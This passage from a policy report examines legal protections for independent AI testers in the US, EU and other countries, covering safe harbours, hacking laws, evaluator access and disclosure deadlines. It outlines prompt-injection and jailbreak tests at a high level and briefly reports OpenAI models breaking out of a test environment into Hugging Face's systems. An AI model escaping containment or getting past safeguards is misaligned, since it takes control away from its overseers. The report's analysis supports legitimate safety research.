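- They report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would be illegal.
- They don't deliberately look at other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

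These duties make sense for a prompt-injection flaw, which criminals could use before the company fixes it. The 90-day silence makes less sense for ChatGPT's failure to warn Canadian parents, because parents could have acted on the information immediately and attackers had nothing to gain from it.

The proposal can't protect testers from criminal prosecution, because a company can give up only its own right to sue. In some places, generating certain kinds of images is a crime even for a tester, and the paper recommends that governments address this through legislation or statements of prosecution policy.

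Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to run the technical safe harbour. In the first, companies let trusted universities, nonprofits or public bodies decide who gets a research account. Each partner would receive its own API keys, authorise its own researchers, and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's user data. This spares the companies much of the vetting, but it fails if they choose only a few friendly partners.

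In the second approach, researchers use whatever accounts they like, and the company offers a fair appeal if it suspends one. The company publishes its criteria, replies by a deadline and gives reasons. Ideally, an independent body reviews the decision.

Advance authorisation would suit a university laboratory that runs thousands of automated attacks, but it would not have suited the October test, which had to use the ordinary app with its parental controls without OpenAI knowing that the families were invented. Testers who wait to appeal until they are suspended can keep such details secret during the test, but the appeal may come too late. If the company closes the accounts halfway through a comparison and takes a month to reopen them, it may have changed the model in the meantime, so the two halves may no longer be comparable. To reduce this risk, testers could file their plan with a university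 before testing starts and show it to the company only if it suspends them. The paper's appendix outlines a process that combines registration with appeals.

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper describes the scope of this wording as unclear. Cohere, a Canadian developer, already allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its programming interface if testers disclosed flaws properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

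A year later, Stanford HAI still found that no major developer offered testers comprehensive protection. In early 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI was commissioning tests from a network of outsiders it had vetted and selected, some of whom worked as little as five to ten hours a year. The 2024 paper had called for an alternative to such arrangements, because a company that chooses its testers can favour those it likes.

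### Four protections applied to two tests

Two hypothetical tests show how far the present protections go. In the first, a tester hides instructions on their own web page, sends ChatGPT's browsing agent there, and checks whether it reveals details from a dummy account. The second is the bias test described earlier, in which a tester poses as about 1,100 men and 1,100 women who want to start a business and counts how often the chatbot discourages them. The tester uses a script and several accounts, which breaks the terms of service.

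| Protection | Who has to follow it | Prompt-injection test | Bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department charging policy, May 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Fits the definition of security research | Probably outside the definition, but a breach of terms alone does not justify a charge |
| Copyright Office decision, October 2024 | Nobody directly, though a court may find it persuasive | Probably lawful under section 1201, with some doubt if the tester extracts hidden instructions | Probably lawful under section 1201 |
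| Company safe harbours | The company that makes the promise | Usually protected if the product is in scope | Usually unprotected |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour, January 2026 | Companies that opt in, for systems they own or control | Protected if the product is in scope | Probably protected if the product is in scope |

In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make systems safer. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if the section advises against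 the charge.

The prompt-injection test easily fits this definition. A chatbot that discourages women from starting businesses is unfair, but it is hard to call that a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received any by the time it announced its own safe harbour.

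The bias tester gets more help from a part of the policy that isn't about research. It bars prosecutors from bringing charges merely because someone broke a restriction in a website's terms. The department's examples include using fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental sites, which is similar to what the bias tester does and the October researchers did. This help is less certain after a ban, because the policy directs prosecutors to focus on people who have no authorisation at all.

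Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy doesn't affect civil claims under the CFAA, so companies can still sue. State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy, and the Justice Department can change it without asking Congress.

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers bypass access controls on AI platforms to study bias and to share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended refusing it. The Register's reasons mostly favor testers, because they imply that the usual testing methods probably don't violate section 1201.

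The U.S. Copyright Office considered whether each supposed lock counts as one under the statute. A password system does, and hacking through it could violate the law. But a banned researcher who opens a new account gives the system a valid password, and most district courts that have considered similar conduct don't regard it as circumvention. A rate limit, which caps how many questions a user may send in a given time, isn't a lock because it requires the user to refrain from doing something rather than to supply a key. Filters and safety training don't qualify either, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through them. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, and any penalty for it comes from the company's terms.

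The Register also thought that if a company did have a claim, all four factors of fair use, the main defence in copyright law, would favour the researchers. An exemption might do harm by implying that everything outside it was illegal. It also wouldn't stop companies from suspending accounts, and the Register quoted the safe harbour paper's own statement that legal protection does not prevent this.

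Under this reasoning, neither invented test seems to involve circumvention, though the prompt-injection test is slightly less certain. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the Copyright Office in these proceedings, agreed with most of the analysis but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model, would be circumvention. A tester whose planted text makes the agent reveal its system prompt would be relying on the Register's view over the NTIA's.

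The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that researchers threatened under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act may now have grounds to call the threat baseless, but it stresses that the decision is not an exemption. The Register of Copyrights was giving an opinion on the evidence presented, parts of which the Copyright Office called thin, and a judge could disagree. An existing exemption covers security research, but it requires either a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the computer's owner, so it is little use to someone testing a chatbot on the company's servers without permission.

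In the next round, the first comments on ten classes of proposed exemptions are due on December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The petition deadline passed in August, so a proposal that missed it will probably have to wait another three years.

A company's safe harbour is the most direct protection against a lawsuit from that company, but the wording varies widely. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of its policy, and it allows limited exceptions to its site rules. It also won't give a researcher's name to an affected third party without written permission. IBM (2025) uses most of the Justice Department's definition of good faith but adds itself to the list of those the research must avoid harming. A researcher might reasonably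 wonder whether publishing an embarrassing result about an IBM product counts as harm.

Both policies deal with security research. The prompt-injection test would usually qualify if the product is in scope, although a tester who plants the instructions on someone else's website would also need the site's permission. The bias test usually would not qualify. OpenAI's 2024 wording might cover it if a university ran it as "academic model safety research", but a consumer group would have a harder time claiming to be academic.

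Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in early 2026, covers testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Testers should do only the minimum needed to prove that the vulnerability exists. For prompt injection, that could mean a few successful attacks on a dummy account. The rule is plainly meant for flaws that one demonstration can establish, though a bias tester could argue that 2,200 conversations are the minimum needed to prove a gap of five percentage points.

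HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026, to close this gap. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide, the framework covers tests of behaviour particular to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and safety bypasses, so the bias test probably falls within it. Research on conventional software comes under HackerOne's older safe harbour, and a company can adopt either one without the other.

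The guide also handles good faith better than the older policies do. The company may not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. But the guide doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, so a researcher might still have to argue good faith in court if the company won't agree.

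The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, the bank can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't make that promise for OpenAI. Adopting the framework also doesn't widen a programme's scope to include products that the company has left out.

The framework's effect is unclear. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The launch announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but names no company that had adopted the AI safe harbour. To find out whether a company has adopted it, a tester has to look for the badge on that company's page.

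None of the four protections guarantees that a tester will keep their account. The two government measures don't affect whom a company accepts as a customer. Under HackerOne's framework, an exemption from a company's terms would remove one reason for a ban, but the announced commitments don't include keeping accounts open or hearing appeals. Protection from account bans matters most for the bias tester, who faces little risk of prosecution and probably little risk of a lawsuit.

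### Why whistleblower laws don't help

Whistleblower laws generally forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing, and the typical remedies are reinstatement and back pay. If OpenAI fired an engineer for telling a regulator that the parental alerts weren't working in Canada, the engineer might have a claim. The outside researchers who found the same fault would not have one if OpenAI closed their eight accounts, because they were customers, not employees.

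Some whistleblower laws cover contractors and, depending on their wording, might protect an auditor who works on a company's premises. Other evaluators have to negotiate their own protection. This is one reason the evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asked for protection from retaliation as a condition of working inside AI companies. A volunteer with a $20 subscription has no contract to negotiate, and would have to pay for a lawyer or find a legal defence fund willing to help.

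### Bad actors who pose as researchers

Companies restrict what users can do to stop people who want to cause harm, and they object that a safe harbour would give such people an excuse. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards. The Register of Copyrights had a similar worry about letting people use third-party servers without permission. The Register also mentioned that the cost of running AI models for heavy users could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

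Longpre and colleagues reply that a company doesn't need to know in advance who is honest, because the protection depends on what the tester does. If a dispute reaches court, the tester has to show that they followed the disclosure policy. Someone who sold a jailbreak or kept strangers' data couldn't show this and would be as exposed to a lawsuit as before. They add that strict enforcement deters honest people more than criminals, so criminals end up knowing more about the system's weaknesses than the people trying to fix them.

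This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because courts judge conduct after the fact anyway. It is less convincing for account bans, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether to cut someone off, and a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. If the prompts concern biological weapons, a person later found to have acted in bad faith still has the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). It is reasonable to vet people before this kind of work, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their biology bounties.

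But the danger of biological weapons is a poor reason to ban someone who asks a chatbot 2,200 times for business advice. Each answer is harmless, and the worst someone posing as a tester could do is run up the company's computing bill, which a spending limit would prevent. A company could therefore exclude weapons and cyberattacks from its technical safe harbour and offer it for most other subjects at little risk.

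Misinformation testing is harder to distinguish from misuse, because a researcher and a propagandist may both ask for 500 false news stories about an election and differ only in what they do with them. A test plan filed with a university beforehand would be useful evidence of research, because a propagandist is unlikely to have one.

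## How legal protection differs between countries

US agencies and companies wrote most of the protections described so far, and testers outside the US benefit only partly from them. The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules for outside testers of AI, though those rules cover few testers. In most other countries, testers have to work out how a general law against hacking, often written before chatbots existed, applies to them.

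### What the EU's Code of Practice gives evaluators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those that make the most advanced models, which carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

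A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the EU market. Besides running its own tests, it must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies if the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the signatory knows of no other difference that would materially add to the risk.

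A signatory can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for them early and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception looks generous because the signatory writes the call, so it could offer poor terms, attract no suitable applicants, and still argue that it had complied.

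The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It doesn't settle whether an ordinary fee for one evaluation counts as financial dependence.

After release, signatories to the Code must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought where these exist, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Ordinary accounts can't provide access to that last version, which lets a tester see what the model would do if someone got past its filters. The company chooses the evaluators using criteria it must publish, which can be stricter for more sensitive access. It doesn't have to give any of this access if the model counts as similarly safe. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points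 out that the Code never explains what "appropriate" access means in practice, and proposes a scale of access levels to define it.

In the same part of the Code, signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks), unless there are exceptional circumstances, such as publication materially raising the risk. The 2024 safe harbour proposal accepted a usual delay of 90 days.

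On paper, this protects testers better than anything available to them in the United States. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, which HackerOne's framework doesn't cover. Signatories also may not train their models on an evaluator's test questions without permission, so the questions stay useful for later tests.

But the promise covers evaluators whom the company has selected. The researchers who set up family accounts on ChatGPT in October 2026 acted on their own initiative, so they probably couldn't claim it. Their subject is also a poor fit. The Code mentions discrimination and public mental health as examples a company should consider when it draws up its own list of systemic risks. But to stay on the list, a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a failure to deliver a warning to parents is not. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit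 whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has asked for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions of the Code.

It is also unclear how an evaluator would enforce the promise. The Code is a commitment that companies use to satisfy a regulator, not a contract with each tester. An evaluator who lost access could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that any person or organisation can now report a suspected breach through the Office's complaint tool. A separate whistleblower channel takes confidential reports from people who work with an AI provider, who might include an auditor on the company's premises.

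In early September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) noted that the AI Act still binds it. None of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are on the list. An evaluator of a Meta or DeepSeek model therefore can't hold the company to the Code's promise of no retaliation.

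### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussion isn't sufficient.

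Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. By then the public had learned that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it was new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to particular incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

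Nobody yet knows how strictly the EU's AI Office will treat a company that gives outside evaluators too little access or drops one it dislikes. The European Commission has said that, for companies that signed the Code of Practice, it will focus on whether they follow the Code, which includes the clauses on evaluators. But it has few people to check compliance. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect.

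An open letter from the Future Society and two other civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. For example, a company can report that it gave "adequate" access to an "adequate number" of outside evaluators, but neither term is defined, so the company judges its own compliance unless the evaluators speak up.

### Researchers' access to platform data

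The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers stronger rights than the AI Act does, but these cover access to data and do not include testing. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must also undergo independent audits.

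Article 40 offers two routes. For public data, such as posts and view counts, a researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure, and request only what the research needs. Staff of nonprofits qualify, so a consumer group can use this route.

To get data the public can't see, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher", which requires affiliation with a research organisation and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, research organisations can include civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission, though an ordinary consumer association might struggle to show that it does. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, makes the final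 decision and sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, for instance because the data would reveal trade secrets. This route opened on October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not require researchers to live in the EU, so a university in Nairobi could apply for data. However, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so the university could get data about teenagers in Ireland but not in Kenya.

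The European Commission has enforced the EU's rules on researchers' access to public data at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the company obstructed researchers, including through terms of service that barred eligible ones from collecting public data automatically. US law gives researchers no comparable protection from a platform's terms.

Article 40 applies to a chatbot only if it is part of a service that the Commission has designated. Grok replies to people in public posts on X, which is a designated platform, so researchers can request those replies just as they can request other posts. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had handled the risks of building Grok into its service. ChatGPT is a separate service, and at the start of 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. OpenAI had reported about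 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for designation. Testers should check the Commission's public list of designated services before they rely on Article 40.

Even then, the public-data route would yield little, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. The vetted route could be very useful. A vetted researcher might ask how many warnings OpenAI sent to parents in each EU country last month, which a researcher couldn't learn from eight test accounts. But if the Commission had designated only search, OpenAI might reply that parental warnings have nothing to do with it.

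### Hacking laws and their room for research

Most tests run from an ordinary account are far from hacking. Legal risk arises when a tester gets past a barrier, or when a prosecutor treats a breach of the company's terms as unauthorised access.

EU countries share a minimum standard, Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems. It requires them to criminalise intentional access "without right" gained by infringing a security measure. A recital adds that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but aren't strictly bound by them. Still, this one puts European testers in roughly the same position as Americans under the *Van Buren* ruling and the Justice Department's policy.

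Some member states also protect people who do get past a barrier, if they intend to report the flaw. Belgium has had such a rule since February 2023, and it is now part of the country's cybersecurity law of April 26, 2024. A researcher can examine a system without the owner's permission if they have no fraudulent or harmful intent and do only what is needed to confirm the flaw. They must send a first notice to the owner and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority, within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish without the Centre's consent.

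Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025. Researchers must aim only to find and report vulnerabilities they didn't create, and may earn nothing from the work beyond normal professional pay. They must report vulnerabilities immediately and delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair. The exemption doesn't cover phishing, password theft or attacks that overload a service.

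Germany has drafted an exemption for security research. Section 202a of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection, whatever the motive. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000 under this section. He had found a database password stored in readable form in a company's software and used it to look at the database, which exposed the details of about 700,000 shoppers. An appeal court upheld the conviction that November. In the same month the justice ministry published a draft under which access would no longer be unauthorised if its purpose was to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible. The governing coalition collapsed within days. The next government, which took office in May 2025, promised legal certainty for security research in its coalition agreement, but that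 promise gives researchers no legal defence.

Like the Justice Department's policy, these exemptions are for security research and probably don't cover bias tests. But a bias tester who logs in with a valid password and asks questions hasn't infringed a security measure, so they shouldn't need an exemption. Prompt injection is a harder case because text that makes an agent hand over private data could count as getting past a security measure. A Belgian tester who tries it on a dummy account has a clearer defence than a German one.

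Section 1 of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to do anything with the intention of gaining access that one knows is unauthorised, even without getting past a security measure. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. British courts have also read "unauthorised" more broadly than the US Supreme Court. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts but opened others, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that permission to access some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. A company might argue by analogy that permission to chat with its model doesn't include permission to attack it, though that argument would be weak for questions typed into the ordinary chat box.

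Britain's Computer Misuse Act contains no defence for research. Security firms have campaigned for one for years, and the government began to review the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities within set safeguards. Until Parliament passes one, a British researcher has to get permission or rely on prosecutors to decide that a prosecution isn't in the public interest.

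India, Kenya, Brazil and Singapore all have hacking laws that contain no express exemption for good-faith research. They differ mainly in what the prosecution has to prove:

- India's Information Technology Act 2000 makes people liable to pay compensation if they access a computer without the owner's permission (section 43). It becomes a crime, with up to three years in prison, only if they act "dishonestly or fraudulently" (section 66). An honest researcher therefore has a fair answer to a criminal charge and a weaker one to a claim for damages.
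- Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018 requires proof that the person infringed security measures and knew the access was unauthorised (section 14). The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of five million shillings, or both.
- Article 154-A of Brazil's Penal Code punishes anyone who invades another person's device to obtain, alter or destroy data without the user's authorisation. A 2021 amendment raised the penalty to between one and four years in prison and removed the requirement that the intruder break a security mechanism.
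- Singapore's Computer Misuse Act 1993 follows the British model and has a similar maximum of two years for a first offence. Firms that sell penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on a client's systems, also need a licence under the Cybersecurity Act 2018.

Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours that protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. None of the hacking laws above protects against both. The Belgian and Portuguese exemptions come closest, but neither requires a company to keep a tester's account open.

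### Testing across borders

A test that involves several countries has to satisfy the laws of each, and governments can also cut off the access it depends on. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and users in allied countries lost access without warning. Lawfare, a US legal publication, reported in October that Anthropic had restored the models on July 1. A monitor halfway through comparing British and Kenyan accounts would have lost about three weeks and might have had to abandon the comparison.

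AI companies also limit who can use their systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused customers majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. A tester in Shanghai who disguises their location to reach ChatGPT breaks the terms just by using it, and a company could fairly say that its safe harbour was not meant for such testers.

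Testing Chinese chatbots from abroad raises different problems, including limits on exporting data. Brundage and colleagues single out China as the most notable country that produces many advanced models but lags on third-party assessment. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, operators of critical information infrastructure must store personal information and "important data" collected in the country on servers there, and must pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Since March 2024, other organisations have generally been able to export non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without a government assessment or a filed contract, but sensitive information, such as health details, still needs one of the official procedures. This requirement affects a monitor that collects real users' conversations, which are full of sensitive details. The EU's data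 protection law also restricts exports of such data.

A team can avoid most of these rules by testing with fictional users, keeping each country's records in that country and sharing only the totals. These steps don't help with security flaws, because China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. A researcher in Beijing who finds a prompt injection flaw in a Chinese agent may tell the company, but must wait until the flaw is public before telling a partner in Brussels.

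### One test from four countries

Suppose consumer groups in Belgium, the United Kingdom, India and Kenya repeat the October test of parental warnings on a US company's chatbot. One tester notices that the link to the parent's alert page ends in a short code, and suspects that a different code would open another family's page. The tester could check by trying another code.

The company has published a safe harbour that authorises good-faith security research on the product and waives claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The table applies national laws as of the start of 2026.

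| Country | Main hacking law | Asking questions from invented accounts | Trying another family's code | Does the US promise help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Criminal Code, with the research exemption in the law of April 26, 2024 | Lawful in all likelihood; breaks the terms | Allowed if the tester does no more than necessary, gives notice within 24 hours and does not publish without consent | Somewhat; the exemption already covers the most serious risk |
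| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Probably lawful; breaks the terms | Probably an offence without permission | Yes, as evidence that the company consented |
| India | Information Technology Act 2000 | Probably lawful; breaks the terms | Liability for compensation; a crime only if dishonest or fraudulent | Yes, as evidence of permission, but it waives no Indian claim |
| Kenya | Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018 | Probably lawful; breaks the terms | Probably an offence, if a guessed code counts as infringing a security measure | Yes, as evidence that the tester thought the access was authorised |

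The country hardly matters for the test as planned, because all four groups can ask their questions with little risk of prosecution, though they could all lose their accounts. The laws differ on whether a group may try the code. The Belgian group can legally try it once and report what it saw. The British and Kenyan groups would be wiser to tell the company what they suspect and let its staff check.

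The waiver and the authorisation in the company's promise also differ in how well they protect testers abroad. US hacking law can apply to someone abroad who accesses a computer in the United States, so the waiver removes a real but remote risk for all four groups. However, it has no effect on a claim under Indian or Kenyan law. The authorisation is more useful because, under British, Indian and Kenyan law, it matters whether the person in charge of the computer agreed to the access. A company that wants to protect testers abroad should therefore state plainly that it and its foreign subsidiaries authorise the research. The subsidiaries matter because OpenAI's customers in most of Europe, for example, contract with an Irish company.

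Even a well-drafted authorisation doesn't bind a prosecutor in Nairobi or London, although it would make a conviction much harder to get. The company also can't consent on behalf of the other family, who could complain to a data protection authority about both the tester and the company.

If the company closes the accounts, the promise is little help unless it mentions suspensions. To challenge the closure, a group would need a court that could hear its case. EU law generally lets consumers sue a foreign company in their own country, though a Belgian group that tests products for a living might not count as a consumer. The Kenyan group might have agreed to bring any dispute in California.

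## How testers get credit and the right to publish

Permission to test a system doesn't always include permission to publish the results. Even Belgium's exemption for security research requires official consent before publication. For many testers a public result matters as much as payment, because it helps them get the next job or grant.

### What credit is worth

The simplest form of credit is a named acknowledgement, usually a line of thanks on the company's website. A security flaw may also get a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries can name the finder. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that the firm Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which let a stranger extract a user's data by sending an email. Bounty platforms run leaderboards that rank hunters by their accepted reports.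 AI developers mention outside tests in a model's system card, the document they publish with the model to describe its abilities and risks. Testers can also write up the work under their own names.

Freelancers need credit that a prospective client can check quickly. An identifier is best for this because it is permanent and doesn't depend on any one bounty platform. A high place on a leaderboard can bring invitations to private programmes that pay more, and an acknowledgement helps a beginner who has no other record. Freelancers get less from system cards, which usually name organisations, and from papers, which take weeks of unpaid writing.

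Universities hire and promote largely on publications, so academic testers need authorship. An acknowledgement or an identifier adds little to a CV, and a leaderboard place adds even less. A system card helps if it cites the academic's paper. Delay can also hurt them, since a doctoral student who waits a year for a company's approval may find that another team has published the same result.

An organisation with donors has to show them that its work made a difference. Few donors know what an identifier or a leaderboard place means, but a mention in a system card is good evidence that the developer took the tests seriously. But the developer writes the card. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it reports outside assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. SecureBio, a nonprofit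 that tests models for biological risks, publishes its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that its findings aren't taken out of context.

Most of these rewards favour security work. The CVE catalogue covers vulnerabilities, so a chatbot's tendency to discourage women from starting businesses won't get a CVE number. The tester who proves it has to rely on authorship for credit.

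### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Security researchers usually publish through coordinated disclosure, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. The tester reports the flaw privately, and the company confirms it and starts on a fix. The tester stays silent until the fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes. Then the tester, the company or both publish the details and credit the tester. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Because of the deadline, a company can't keep a flaw secret just by ignoring the report.

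This works for some AI flaws. If a browsing agent leaks private details through the web addresses it opens, OpenAI can block that route and protect every user the same day, because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the extra 30 days would serve no purpose. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have, so a jailbreak may still be dangerous to publish long after the fix.

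Other flaws are never clearly fixed. The chatbot in the earlier example discourages 25% of women and 20% of men from starting a business. Suppose the company retrains it and reports on day 89 that the figure for women has fallen to 22%. The tester has to decide whether that counts as a repair. Checking the claim would take more work than finding the flaw did, because detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 6,500 conversations per group, compared with 1,100 for a gap of five at the same standard of proof.

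A short notice period suits this kind of flaw better than a repair deadline because, as with the missing parental warnings, delaying publication longer would protect nobody. The company gets a week or two to point out errors and prepare a reply, and then the tester publishes whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.

Deadlines also work poorly when one flaw affects several companies. In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a method for generating strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer questions they should refuse. The researchers developed the strings on open models, but some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing. The companies could block particular strings, but anyone with the method could generate more.

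A tester who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to notify each one, and each has its own form and its own estimate of how long a repair takes. If the fastest company announces its repair after a month, it may tip off people who want to attack the others. If everyone waits for the slowest, the tester may never publish. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, asked developers to invest in a common system, which they and 32 co-authors set out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The system would include coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers.

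The CERT Coordination Center passes reports of software vulnerabilities to the affected companies and normally publishes them 45 days after the first report, whether or not patches exist. A similar centre for AI would need similar authority to set one publication date for every company. Without it, the slowest company could hold up publication.

### Who controls publication

Bounty hunters have the least freedom to publish when the prize is for a dangerous jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic both require anyone who tries for their biology prizes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Winners get the money but may have trouble using the win to find more work, because the agreement covers the proof of their skill. The companies could help by publishing winners' names without their methods.

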